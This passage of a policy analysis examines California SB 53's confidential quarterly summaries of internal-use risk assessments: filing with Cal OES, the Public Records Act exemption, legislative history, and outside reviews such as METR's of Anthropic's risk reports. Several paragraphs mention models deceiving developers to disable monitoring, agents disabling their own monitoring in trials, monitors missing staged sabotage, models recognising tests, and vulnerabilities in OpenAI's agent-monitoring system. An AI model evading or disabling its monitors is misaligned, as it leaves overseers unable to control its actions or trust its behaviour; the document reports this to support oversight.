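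How early the summary arrives also depends partly on chance. If the company in the example delayed its release to 20 June, the summary of 31 March would arrive 81 days before the public report. For Mythos Preview, a summary filed on 31 March would have reached Cal OES a week before Anthropic's announcement, but five weeks after staff began using the model. If internal use had started on 1 April, the next quarterly summary would not have been due for three months.

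These dates don't determine when the developer must carry out the assessment. The act leaves that timing to the developer's framework. A company could test a model thoroughly in December, before staff use it, or in late March, after they have used it for weeks. It could therefore send its summary promptly even if it did the assessment too late.

### Filing with Cal OES

Developers reach the secure portal through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the California Department of Technology directs them to the same centre. The Cal OES page reproduces subdivision (d) in full but includes no template, list of topics or guidance on length. By contrast, section 22757.13(a) of the act requires the reporting system for incidents to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. No equivalent list exists for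 summaries, so two companies could submit documents with almost nothing in common.

Cal OES could publish a voluntary template without a change in the law. It might include fields for the models covered, the dates of the developer's assessments and any important changes since the last filing. This would make gaps easier to spot, though it would not ensure that a company's claims are true. The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, published in November 2026, treats many such choices about how to carry out the law as still open.

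The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to run both reporting systems, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The whole agency was to have 1,914 positions. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General leads, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million for its own work under the act. Legislators considered the bill without an estimate of Cal OES's costs because late amendments came after the fiscal analysis.

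If eight companies filed each quarter, Cal OES would receive 32 summaries a year, which two people could probably read. Checking them would be much harder, because it would require people who can judge whether a test of a model's ability to deceive its monitors was any good. Cal OES has at least one person with a background in the field, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report while at Oxford before joining the agency.

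### What Cal OES must do with a summary

Section 22757.13(b) requires Cal OES to provide a way for large developers to submit summaries confidentially, and to take "all necessary precautions" to protect those summaries. The agency must limit access to personnel with a specific need to know and guard the documents against unauthorised access. These precautions are sensible because a candid summary might describe how a model could escape its controls.

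The act does not require anyone at Cal OES to review a summary, reply to the developer or follow up on a worrying result. Subdivision (d) of section 22757.13 provides that the agency "shall review" incident reports that developers submit, but it does not mention internal-use summaries. Cal OES could therefore store every summary securely without reading any and still meet its express duties.

Cal OES staff can read the summaries and ask a developer questions, but the act does not oblige the developer to answer. The act also does not let the agency demand the full assessment, inspect the model or order the company to stop using it. If staff learned from a summary that a company was running a dangerous system with weak controls, Cal OES would have to rely on persuasion or on powers in other laws.

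If a model deceives its developer to disable monitoring during ordinary internal work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report a critical safety incident and Cal OES must review the report. Oddly, the same behavior in a test designed to provoke it is not a reportable incident. The finding may appear only in the next quarterly summary, which Cal OES has no duty to review, even though the test may have exposed the weakness before it could do any harm.

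### Why a federal rule would not replace the summaries

The act lets developers follow a federal rule in place of some California requirements, but not the requirement to submit internal-use summaries. Under section 22757.13(h), Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard is treated as complying with section 22757.13 for as long as it does so.

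"This section" means 22757.13, which contains the duty to report incidents. The duty to send summaries is in 22757.12. Section 22757.13 mentions the summaries only to require Cal OES to provide a filing system and protect what it receives.

The designated federal rule would not have to require any reports to California. A developer that chose this route might stop sending incident reports to Cal OES but still have to send it a summary of any internal-use assessment every three months. Cal OES would then keep receiving the summaries, which it has no duty to review, but lose the incident reports, which it must review. Congress could end the duty to send summaries by passing a law that overrides it, but Cal OES could not end it by designating a federal rule.

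## Who can read the confidential summaries, and why were they closed to the public?

Within the state government, only personnel with a specific need to know may read an internal-use summary. Members of the public can't obtain one from the state because section 22757.13(f) exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature gave public safety as its reason. But until September 2025, the bill would have required developers to publish redacted versions of their internal-use assessments. Legislators dropped that requirement a week before the Assembly's vote, among other changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents.

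### How the Public Records Act normally works

Under the Public Records Act, government records are presumed open to the public. Anyone can ask a state or local agency for a record without giving a reason, and the agency ordinarily has ten days to decide whether to release it. The law firm Richards, Watson & Gershon (2023), in a handbook on the act for city officials, traces this right to article I, section 3 of the state Constitution.

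An agency needs a legal ground to withhold a record. Some exemptions cover particular kinds of record, such as personnel files. Hundreds more are in other statutes, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *CPRA Primer* (2023), and section 7927.705 of the Government Code incorporates them into the California Public Records Act. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must normally release the rest, provided it can reasonably separate the two.

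Where no specific exemption applies, an agency can still withhold a record under the general balancing test in section 7922.000. It must show that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A requester who disagrees can take the agency to court. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the constitutional right makes this test favor disclosure, because most reasons for secrecy have no constitutional backing.

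### What the exemption changes

Without subdivision (f), if a reporter asked Cal OES for every internal-use summary it received in March, the agency's lawyers would have to go through each one. They might withhold a paragraph about training methods as a trade secret and another about an unrepaired weakness under the balancing test, then release the rest. A judge could review each of those decisions.

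Subdivision (f) lets Cal OES refuse the whole request because it exempts "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" as a class. Nobody has to weigh secrecy against disclosure or look for passages that are safe to release. A summary that contains no secrets is as exempt as one that describes how a model could escape its controls. The exemption has no end date, so it would still cover a summary about a model the company retired ten years earlier.

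The limits of the exempt class are less clear. A letter in which a developer tells Cal OES which filing schedule it has chosen is not a report of an assessment, and neither is a log of which companies have filed and when. Cal OES would need some other ground to withhold these. The Constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, so a reporter who asked for them would have a reasonable case. A staff memo that quotes a summary at length is a harder case, because the agency could probably remove the quotations but might have to release some of what its staff wrote around them.

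### Permission to refuse, or a ban on release?

An exemption from the Public Records Act usually allows an agency to withhold a record but doesn't require it to. Californians Aware, an open-government group, complained in *Top 10 Points to Remember about Exemptions* (2004) that officials often misstate the law when they tell people "We can't give that out", because many exemptions leave the choice to them. The California Legislature's *AB473* (2021) reorganised and renumbered the act but kept this rule in Section 7921.500, which allows agencies to open records that fall under the act's main exemptions unless another law prohibits it.

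The exemption in SB 53 is not one of the Public Records Act's main exemptions, but its wording has a similar effect. It removes the duty to release the summaries but does not prohibit releasing them. If SB 53 contained nothing else on the subject, Cal OES could publish a summary whenever it thought the public ought to see it.

The need-to-know rule in subdivision (b)(2) removes most of that freedom by restricting access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". Members of the public are not personnel, so publishing a summary would almost certainly breach this rule. Incident reports are also exempt from the Public Records Act, but the need-to-know rule does not generally apply to them. It may apply to a report of an incident during internal use, because it covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models".

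Whether the law prohibits an agency from releasing a document or only permits it to refuse could decide a lawsuit. A company that learns an agency is about to release its documents can ask a court to prevent it, in what the California Courts of Appeal (2018) called a "reverse-CPRA action", after the initials of the records law. The opinion cited *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District*, a 2012 decision that allowed such suits where the law prohibits the release. The agency's option to refuse is not enough. A developer trying to keep its summary secret would therefore rely mainly on subdivision (b)(2) and have a much weaker case with subdivision (f) alone.

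Cal OES can't show a summary to a favoured journalist and withhold it from everyone else. Public.Law's *Government Code section 7921.505* says that an agency generally waives an exemption when it discloses the exempt record to a member of the public, so Cal OES could not refuse the next person who asked. A disclosure by an employee counts only if the employee was acting within the scope of their job. If an employee leaked a summary without authority, or hackers stole it, Cal OES could probably still refuse requests for its own copy.

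### Who may still see a summary

| Possible reader | Route | Does the act allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES staff | A specific need to know | Yes |
| The Attorney General's lawyers | A need to know, if "personnel" includes them; or a demand to the developer under other laws | Probably, though no clause gives them express access |
| A court | Evidence in a lawsuit | Probably; the judge would decide whether to seal it |
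| Legislators, federal officials and other state agencies | From Cal OES | Doubtful; the clause on sharing reports omits the summaries |
| Anyone the developer chooses | From the developer | Yes; the act does not forbid it |
| A member of the public | A Public Records Act request | No |

The most important unclear case is whether the Attorney General can read the summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue over a deficient summary, and that would be difficult without reading it. The act does not limit "personnel" to Cal OES's own employees, so a state lawyer investigating a suspicious summary could reasonably qualify as personnel.

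The stronger reading is that Cal OES may pass on the summaries, even though legislators left them out of the list of reports it may share. Barring it from sharing them would make the penalty for a deficient summary very hard to enforce, and section 5 of the act requires courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

If the Attorney General sued, the summary would probably become evidence. The Public Records Act does not govern court files, so the exemption would not automatically keep the document out of public view. Someone suing the developer over an accident could also request the company's own copy before trial, because the exemption protects the state's records and does not make the company's copy privileged.

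The contents could also reach officials through an employee. Suppose a safety researcher has reasonable cause to believe that her company violated the act by hiding a serious test result in its summary. She can report this to the Attorney General, who may pass her report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. Her report could then give legislators information that Cal OES probably could not have shared with them.

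A developer can publish its own summary, send it to a federal agency or show it to customers. But Cal OES's copy would stay exempt from public disclosure, so readers could not check that the published version matched the one the state received. They would have to rely on the company's word and on the act's ban on misleading statements.

### Two clauses that leave the summaries out

Under subdivision (e), the Attorney General and Cal OES may send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from covered employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The subdivision does not mention internal-use summaries.

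This omission, combined with the need-to-know rule, probably prevents Cal OES from sending a worrying summary to federal experts who test AI models. The California Department of Technology has no express right to see the summaries either, although it must review the act's definitions each year in light of recent evidence. Cal OES is part of the Governor's office, so a governor dealing with an emergency would have a good claim to need the information, but the sharing clause provides no basis for access.

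Starting in 2027, subdivision (g) requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. That report does not cover the internal-use summaries either. Legislators could go years without an official account of how many summaries Cal OES had received, or whether any described a serious danger. Cal OES could probably volunteer a count, because that would not give anyone access to a summary, but the act does not require one.

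It would be difficult to keep companies anonymous in such a report. If only eight filed, a reader might recognise one from a few details about its model. But incident reports have the same problem, and legislators still required an annual report on those. Telling the Legislature that three of 32 summaries described a model evading its monitors in a test would be useful and would not identify any company.

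The omissions are more striking when compared with the July 2025 committee amendments, which would have required independent audits of large developers, with summaries sent to the Attorney General. Those audit summaries appeared in all four of the clauses below.

| Clause | July 2025 amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the Public Records Act | Incident reports, employee reports, audit summaries | Incident reports, employee reports, internal-use summaries |
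| Finding that justifies the exemption | The same three | The same three, though it refers to internal-use "assessments" |
| Power to share with other officials | The same three | Incident and employee reports only |
| Annual anonymised reports | The same three | Incident and employee reports only |

After legislators dropped the audits, they replaced them with the internal-use summaries in the two clauses that justify and impose secrecy, but not in the two clauses that would have let other officials learn from the documents.

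This could have been deliberate, since the strict need-to-know rule suggests that legislators wanted fewer people to see these summaries than to see incident reports. It could also have been an oversight in a hurried rewrite. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that if only the Attorney General saw incident reports, officials in a position to respond might overlook significant risks. It proposed the sharing power and the annual report as the remedy. The same argument applies to internal-use summaries, and the committee did not explain in its September analysis why they should be treated differently.

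### The reason on record

California voters added the right of access to the state constitution in November 2004, through Proposition 59. Since then, any new statute that limits this right must include findings that demonstrate what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protection. Legislators must therefore give a public reason for secrecy, which courts and voters can examine.

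The California Legislature gave its whole justification for keeping these records confidential in one sentence of Section 6 of SB 53. It found that releasing the contents of incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use, or reports from covered employees could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident".

The part of the rationale about responding to an incident makes sense for incident reports. If a model had just helped someone make a nerve agent, early publicity could warn that person that police were looking for them. An internal-use summary, however, is usually routine and involves no incident.

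The part about public safety fits better. A summary might describe a way around a company's monitoring software that a hacker or a dishonest employee could use. But this justifies withholding only that description, and the exemption covers the entire document. The finding also refers to "assessments", but Cal OES receives only summaries of them, and a company can leave out the most dangerous details.

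Legislators wrote this reason before it applied to internal-use summaries. The July amendments contained an almost identical sentence about incident reports, employee reports and summaries of audits. The final version replaced the audit summaries with "assessments of risks from internal use" and kept the rest of the reasoning. The reason may still be sound, but nothing in the finding shows that anyone considered how well it suited the new document.

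### From publication to confidentiality

The bill's 8 July 2025 version would have required large developers to publish on their websites "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. Each developer would have set the timetable in its safety protocol, the forerunner of the frontier AI framework, and could have redacted sensitive passages if it explained why. Senator Scott Wiener announced the amendments the next day and promised that companies would publish their risk evaluations "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". The state would have received only reports of critical safety incidents, which developers would have sent to the Attorney General.

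The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported publishing the assessments. In its July analysis, the committee argued that serious risks may emerge before release, so publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" understand and prepare for them.

On 16 July the committee made the bill stricter with amendments that required yearly independent audits from 2030, with a high-level summary of each going to the Attorney General within 30 days. The amendments kept the duty to publish internal-use assessments. The committee approved the bill despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

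Most of this disappeared in early September. The 2 September version no longer required audits but, according to the committee's floor analysis, still sent incident reports to the Attorney General. Three days later, further amendments sent those reports to Cal OES instead. They also ended the duty to publish internal-use assessments and introduced the confidential summary, a less detailed document for the state.

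The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change among those made "to address opposition concerns". It also described the bill's benefits more modestly. In July it had described "a holistic transparency framework" that would give insight into a model's development, but in September it described a framework that would give "some insight". The committee kept its argument that serious risks may emerge before release, but dropped the passage about helping experts and the public prepare for them.

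There was little time to object, because the Assembly voted the day after the committee's hearing on 11 September. In its analysis for that hearing, the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

The printed arguments show that haste. The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In a letter about the July version, the Secure AI Project and its allies complained that companies were managing these risks "without any requirement that they inform the public". The Senate's final floor analysis reprinted the letter unchanged, including its references to reporting incidents to the Attorney General. The letter predates the confidential summaries, so it contains no view on them.

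In its letter of support, Anthropic listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements and wrote that the requirements as a whole would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which wanted further changes, objected even to confidential filing and called quarterly summaries unnecessary. They warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the documents from Cal OES, so the law could make people less safe without "ironclad safeguards". In July, they had compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting a plan of its cameras online. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, argued that redaction would not solve the problem, because even a company's explanation of what it had removed could point attackers to a weakness.

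### Would redaction have been enough?

SB 53 lets developers redact the two documents it requires them to publish. One of these, the frontier AI framework, must describe how a company protects unreleased model weights from theft, which is at least as sensitive as much of what an internal-use summary would contain. Publishing redacted summaries was therefore a realistic alternative, and the bill had provided for it two months earlier.

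The best argument for confidentiality is about incentives, and it does not appear in the Legislature's finding. SB 53 does not directly require companies to assess internal use, so a company that had to publish every assessment would have a reason to make fewer, or to write them with journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers in mind. A company may be more willing to admit to a few officials that its monitors missed some staged sabotage than to say so on its website.

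Redaction also can't fully protect information about unreleased models. A published summary could reveal to competitors that a company was using a much stronger model, or reveal to thieves whose weights were worth stealing. Blacking out the model's name would not help much if a report grew from its usual two pages to twenty. The company would choose its own redactions, subject to the Attorney General's power to sue, so a cautious one might remove so much that the public learned almost nothing.

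Only a very small team at Cal OES reads the confidential summaries. One argument for publishing them is that independent researchers could then examine the tests, compare companies and notice when a claim did not match other evidence. Staff at one company could also learn from a failure at another.

Redaction could remove much of the danger of publishing a summary while keeping the useful information. Suppose an agent disabled its own monitoring in 6 of 200 trials, using a permission the company has since withdrawn. The company could delete the name of the permission and the steps the agent took. Readers would still learn that the agent succeeded 3 per cent of the time, and could check whether the rate fell the following quarter.

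The industry groups' warning about hackers gives some support to publishing redacted documents. A company that publishes a redacted document keeps the sensitive details on its own computers, whereas confidential filing collects several companies' weaknesses in one state portal, which is a more attractive target. The groups also quoted the California Report's advice that general details about risks "can be made public without undermining security", while specific vulnerabilities need more careful handling. That advice also supports publishing a redacted version.

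Protecting the confidential documents also costs money. The committee's floor analysis of the 5 September version estimated that Cal OES's duties under the bill, including receiving the summaries, might cost the state in the low millions of dollars a year. The governor later proposed much less, and the Senate's final analysis gave no figure for the agency.

On balance, the safety reason justifies withholding parts of some summaries, but not withholding every summary in full. The incentive argument is stronger, because the law would defeat its own purpose if it discouraged companies from looking for dangers. Yet SB 53 grants this secrecy in return for little disclosure, since it requires less information in an internal-use summary than in a public transparency report.

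Legislators could have asked for a detailed summary for Cal OES and a short, redacted one for the public, perhaps released six months or a year later. The delay would make it harder for rivals to learn about an unreleased model, and most weaknesses would be out of date by the time the public read about them. Companies would still have some reason to do fewer assessments, unless the law also required them to assess their internal use of models.

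## What have the two tracks produced so far?

The public track has produced system cards of uneven quality and at least one public accusation that a developer broke the act. Outsiders cannot read anything the confidential track has produced, and the number of internal-use summaries is not public. Anthropic publishes redacted reports on the risks of its models, including models that only its staff use, and these are the closest public evidence of what the summaries might contain. An outside evaluator has read unredacted versions of some of these reports and twice found the full text less reassuring than the public version.

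### The outside evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1

Large developers must disclose in their transparency reports how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Readers can check this item more easily than most, because evaluators often publish their own accounts. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and the model's system card includes a summary of METR's work. METR (2026) also published that summary on 1 September, with a note on the terms.

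METR assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about its capabilities and the controls on it, and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests itself. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

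| Detail | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of outside involvement | METR made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research | Yes, for assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Length of access | 10 business days | No, though the July 2025 draft did |
| Independence | METR worked under an unpaid agreement | No, though the July 2025 draft did |
| Limits on disclosure | Anthropic could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text | No, though the July 2025 draft did |
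| Basis of the assessment | Mostly data and answers from Anthropic | No |

Anthropic provided evidence for this item, though a single sentence naming METR and its preliminary assessment would have satisfied the act. The extra detail shows how limited the outside check was, since METR mostly judged figures that Anthropic had collected.

Skill at AI research is not among the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so METR's work is little help in judging whether Mythos 5.1 could assist with a biological weapon. Research skill is still indirectly relevant to the definition, because a model that can do research alone may help build one that escapes control.

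### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Large developers must also summarise the other steps they took to meet their frameworks. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not taken some of the steps needed to meet its framework.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI launched without them.

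OpenAI had said in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex that the safeguards were meant for cases where high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous, but this helps it only in part, because the act's good-faith exception covers a company's statements about its compliance, not a failure to follow the framework. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI had to provide them, whatever it later said it had meant. The company could have avoided the argument by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons.

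The Midas Project made its case by comparing the promises in the framework with OpenAI's own account of the release, which it could do because both documents were public. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for internal use, where only the promises are public.

### Grades for the largest developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest outside assessment of the year. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, using evidence that included model cards, research papers and the companies' survey answers. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53.

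The table shows the grades of the five American companies. The last three columns come from the summer 2026 edition and cover the areas closest to the act's subject.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | B- |
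| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | D |

These grades measure quality, so a company can earn a poor one without breaking the law. The information-sharing grade, for example, depends partly on whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, neither of which SB 53 requires. The Index also does not cover whether a company published its model's release date or supported languages.

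The risk-assessment grade is the most relevant to the four summaries that large developers must publish. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and outside testing before release. No company scored above C+, and the three leading companies all scored higher for sharing information than for risk assessment. A transparency law can improve information sharing without changing the risk assessments themselves.

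The reviewers criticized xAI more harshly than any other American company. They found "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including a lack of data on AI research ability, and they found no procedure linking a breach of a danger threshold to a decision about release. Leaving out the data is probably lawful, because the act prescribes no tests. The lack of a procedure is closer to a legal problem, because a large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

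The winter grades predate the law and the summer grades include evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the two editions roughly span the law's first five months. Over that time, one of the five companies improved, two declined and two kept the same grade. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the Future of Life Institute added two indicators and many other things changed. The institute found that as American and European deadlines approached, companies were publishing fuller frameworks, which SB 53 most directly requires, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

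Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges in the same frameworks to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the revised framework within 30 days and gives its reasons.

### What has Cal OES received?

Cal OES's page on the act explains where to file an internal-use summary. It gives no number of summaries received, no names of companies that have filed, no filing schedules and no staff numbers.

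The known clues to the agency's capacity are two positions in the governor's budget and Michael Chen's move there. They do not show how many people, if any, read the summaries.

An outsider can't tell how many summaries Cal OES had received by the end of September 2026. If all five companies in the table are large frontier developers, the total would be 15 if each filed at the end of every quarter, or five if each chose to file every half-year. Cal OES could also have received none from a company that made no assessment of internal use.

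A journalist could try to find out how often each company has filed a summary by requesting a log of filing dates, which the exemption for the summaries probably doesn't cover. The log wouldn't show how long the summaries were.

### Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, the company disclosed that it had built two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model and released neither. Staff were heavily using the more capable one, which the report calls Model 2, to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work.

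A published internal-use summary might reveal this kind of fact, and one argument for confidentiality is that competitors would benefit from knowing it. Anthropic disclosed it anyway, under a code name and without technical details. That weakens the argument for keeping every summary secret, though another company might reasonably judge that disclosure would hurt it more.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The section on misaligned models covers the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions.

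The argument on misalignment consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others are that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes a misaligned model might attempt. These claims correspond closely to the means, motive and opportunity that Delaney and colleagues recommend companies examine.

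An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use. Automated systems review what agents have done, and the company tests how well those systems work. It also confines some agents to closed environments and uses software that can block an action before it happens. The report lists its own weaknesses. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests less informative.

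Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Cal OES would benefit from comparing successive filings in this way, but the act does not require a summary to include any rating.

Anthropic almost certainly has to send Cal OES a summary of an assessment this extensive, at least of the parts about internal use that meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Nothing public shows what it sent. It could have given the agency the full private report, a page of conclusions, or a separate document written for the agency. The redacted report was public on 14 August, 47 days before the next summary was due if Anthropic files at the end of each calendar quarter.

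The act also does not clearly require Anthropic to keep assessing internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its voluntary safety policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin has read it correctly, Anthropic could stop assessing internal use without breaching the framework, and would then have nothing to summarise for Cal OES.

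### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument on behalf of METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

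Their best guess was that, as of July 2026, Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and the training meant to make its models behave well.

That difference affects how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be, and Anthropic's staff were already using a stronger model than any the company had released. Good safeguards would offer some protection as capabilities grow.

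Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This is a more serious criticism than disagreement about the rating, because a method that rates risk as "low" whether it is low or high provides little evidence.

The private version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated one of the main safeguards on internal use.

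This is the most direct evidence available of what confidentiality can hide. Cal OES may know about the weaker monitoring if Anthropic based its summary on the private version, but if Anthropic used the public version, the agency may have the same flattering account as everyone else. SB 53 permits either, provided the summary isn't materially misleading.

METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

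METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response. An internal-use summary could rest on the same faulty survey, and two people at Cal OES with only the summary could not find the missing answer.

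### What the public and private versions disclosed about research speed

The August report also sets an early-warning threshold for automated research at twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

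METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 and Anthropic's best estimate were both below 2. But it left out how close the company had come to that threshold and how unsure it was, which readers most needed to know. The same sentence in an internal-use summary would probably satisfy SB 53, because the act does not require margins of error. Anthropic might not have to mention research speed to Cal OES at all, since faster research is a catastrophic risk under the act only if it contributes to one of the listed harms.

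METR reviewed that section of the report during a wider study of research speed, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

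Outsiders can't fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

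Anthropic's reason differs from the public-safety reason that California's legislators gave for exempting the summaries. Information that helps rivals catch up might endanger the public if those rivals build dangerous models sooner, but it is also commercially valuable. Outsiders can't judge which concern mattered more without seeing the redacted passages.

In both comparisons of the August report, the withheld material made Anthropic's position look worse. The same may not be true of every confidential filing. Both cases involve one company, and Anthropic let METR describe the differences, which a company with more to hide might have refused to do.

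Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside each company might operate outside that company's control, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The assessment ended in mid-March, so it covers only the law's first months.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing its controls on internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the agents, as it existed on and before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported that it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this. A summary to Cal OES could likewise describe a known weakness, when it existed and what the company did about it. It is not public whether OpenAI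 told Cal OES about these vulnerabilities.

### How much work a real check takes

These reviews depended on the consent of the companies, which can limit or withdraw it. Midway through METR's autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

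Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, which comes to nearly 28 weeks of one person's work. To study one main question at one company, the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

Repeating the exercise once a year at eight companies would take about 220 weeks of work. The two positions proposed for Cal OES would supply at most 104 weeks, and those employees would also have to run the incident-reporting system. Even with more staff, the agency would lack the internal data that METR used, because SB 53 doesn't authorize it to demand that data.

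## How does the EU divide disclosure between regulator and public?

Under EU rules, the regulator receives a detailed safety report on each of the most advanced AI models, and the public receives at most a summary of it. The regulator is the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The EU AI Act itself requires developers to publish only a summary of their training content. Any duty to tell the public about a model's dangers comes from a voluntary Code of Practice. The main difference between what the EU regulator and the public receive is the level of detail, whereas in California they receive information on different subjects.

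### Which models the rules cover

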